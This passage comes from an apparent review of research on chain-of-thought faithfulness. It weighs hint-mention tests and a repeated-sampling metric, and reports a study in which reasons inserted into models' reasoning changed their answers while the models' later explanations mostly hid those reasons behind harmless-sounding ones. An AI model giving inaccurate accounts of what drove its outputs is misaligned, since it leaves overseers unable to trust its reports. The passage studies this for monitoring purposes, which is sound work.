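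Zaman and Srivastava object to calling all reasoning that omits the hint unfaithful. A network's computation involves many factors at once, and any short written account has to leave some out, so a text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They found that other tests often disagreed with the hint test. When they replaced reasoning that omitted the hint with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model. But this only confirms that the text affected the answer, and a rationalisation can affect the answer too.

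Their more direct evidence comes from repeated sampling. If a model leaves out the hint because it has to be selective, they reason, it should mention the hint in some other attempt. They sampled 128 responses per question, kept those that gave the hinted answer, and estimated the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses kept, c is the number that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint, the probability was close to 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. With the metadata and black squares hints, more attempts made little difference in the small models. In Qwen-3-32B, the probability rose with more attempts for each of the three hints.

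These results show that a model can mention the hint, but they reveal little about the responses that don't mention it. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The curve would rise in the same way if the model were faithful in 13% of its responses and unfaithful in the rest. Zaman and Srivastava recognise this possibility, but argue that occasional faithfulness would produce similar growth for every type of hint. Growth could differ between types, however, because it depends on the chance of a mention in each response. If that chance is 0.1%, the probability after 16 responses is only 1.6%, and the curve looks flat.

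The language model that judged the texts made many errors, which adds to the uncertainty. When it reported a mention of the hint, it was right only 36% of the time, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their other tests on texts without any words from the hint, and the conclusions held. Repeated sampling is more sensitive to false alarms than those tests, because one false alarm is enough to make a group of responses count as faithful. If the judge wrongly reported a mention in 5% of texts that don't mention the hint, 16 such texts would produce at least one false alarm 56% of the time.

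Part of this disagreement is about the word "faithful". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* requires a faithful account to be complete. Whether an incomplete account counts as unfaithful hardly matters to an overseer trying to discover a leaked answer key, since the text doesn't reveal the key either way. It matters more to someone deciding whether to believe the steps the text does contain. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions a proposal by Levy and colleagues to view reasoning as an "externalized computational state" instead of a message. On that view, there is no particular reason for a model to write down a hint that is still in its prompt.

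Mentioning the hint does not prove that the reasoning is faithful either, because a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that such tests never check whether the computation that produced an explanation drew on the real cause. An explanation could name the right cause just because that cause is a plausible guess.

### Asking the model afterwards

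In the opposite case, an influence appears openly in the reasoning, but the model later leaves it out of its explanation. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then inserted a reason to avoid that item at the start of the model's reasoning. For Einstein, the extreme reason was that he was human and the model hated humans, and the plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The researchers then asked the model why it had left Einstein out.

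| Model | Lists with the usual item: no insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason | Explanations that disclose the extreme reason | Explanations that disclose the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text had a very large effect on the lists, but the models seldom acknowledged it. They usually gave a harmless reason instead, such as wanting to include a range of scientific fields. Qwen3-235B usually disclosed the plausible reason but not the extreme one, so an inability to refer back to its reasoning cannot explain why it left out the extreme one.

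The exact rates are less certain. Hao and colleagues counted an explanation as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own, so milder admissions did not count. They also say both that they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing and that they asked it in all 30,000 runs. If they asked it every time, the rates for DeepSeek-R1 are too low, because 44% of its lists in the plausible condition still contained the item, so there was nothing to disclose. Excluding those lists could raise its disclosure rate from 35% to as much as 63%.

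The experiment tests a later explanation, not the reasoning that came before the answer. A monitor could have read the inserted sentence in that reasoning. For an overseer with access to both texts, the original reasoning was the better source in this case, even though the model had not written the decisive sentence.
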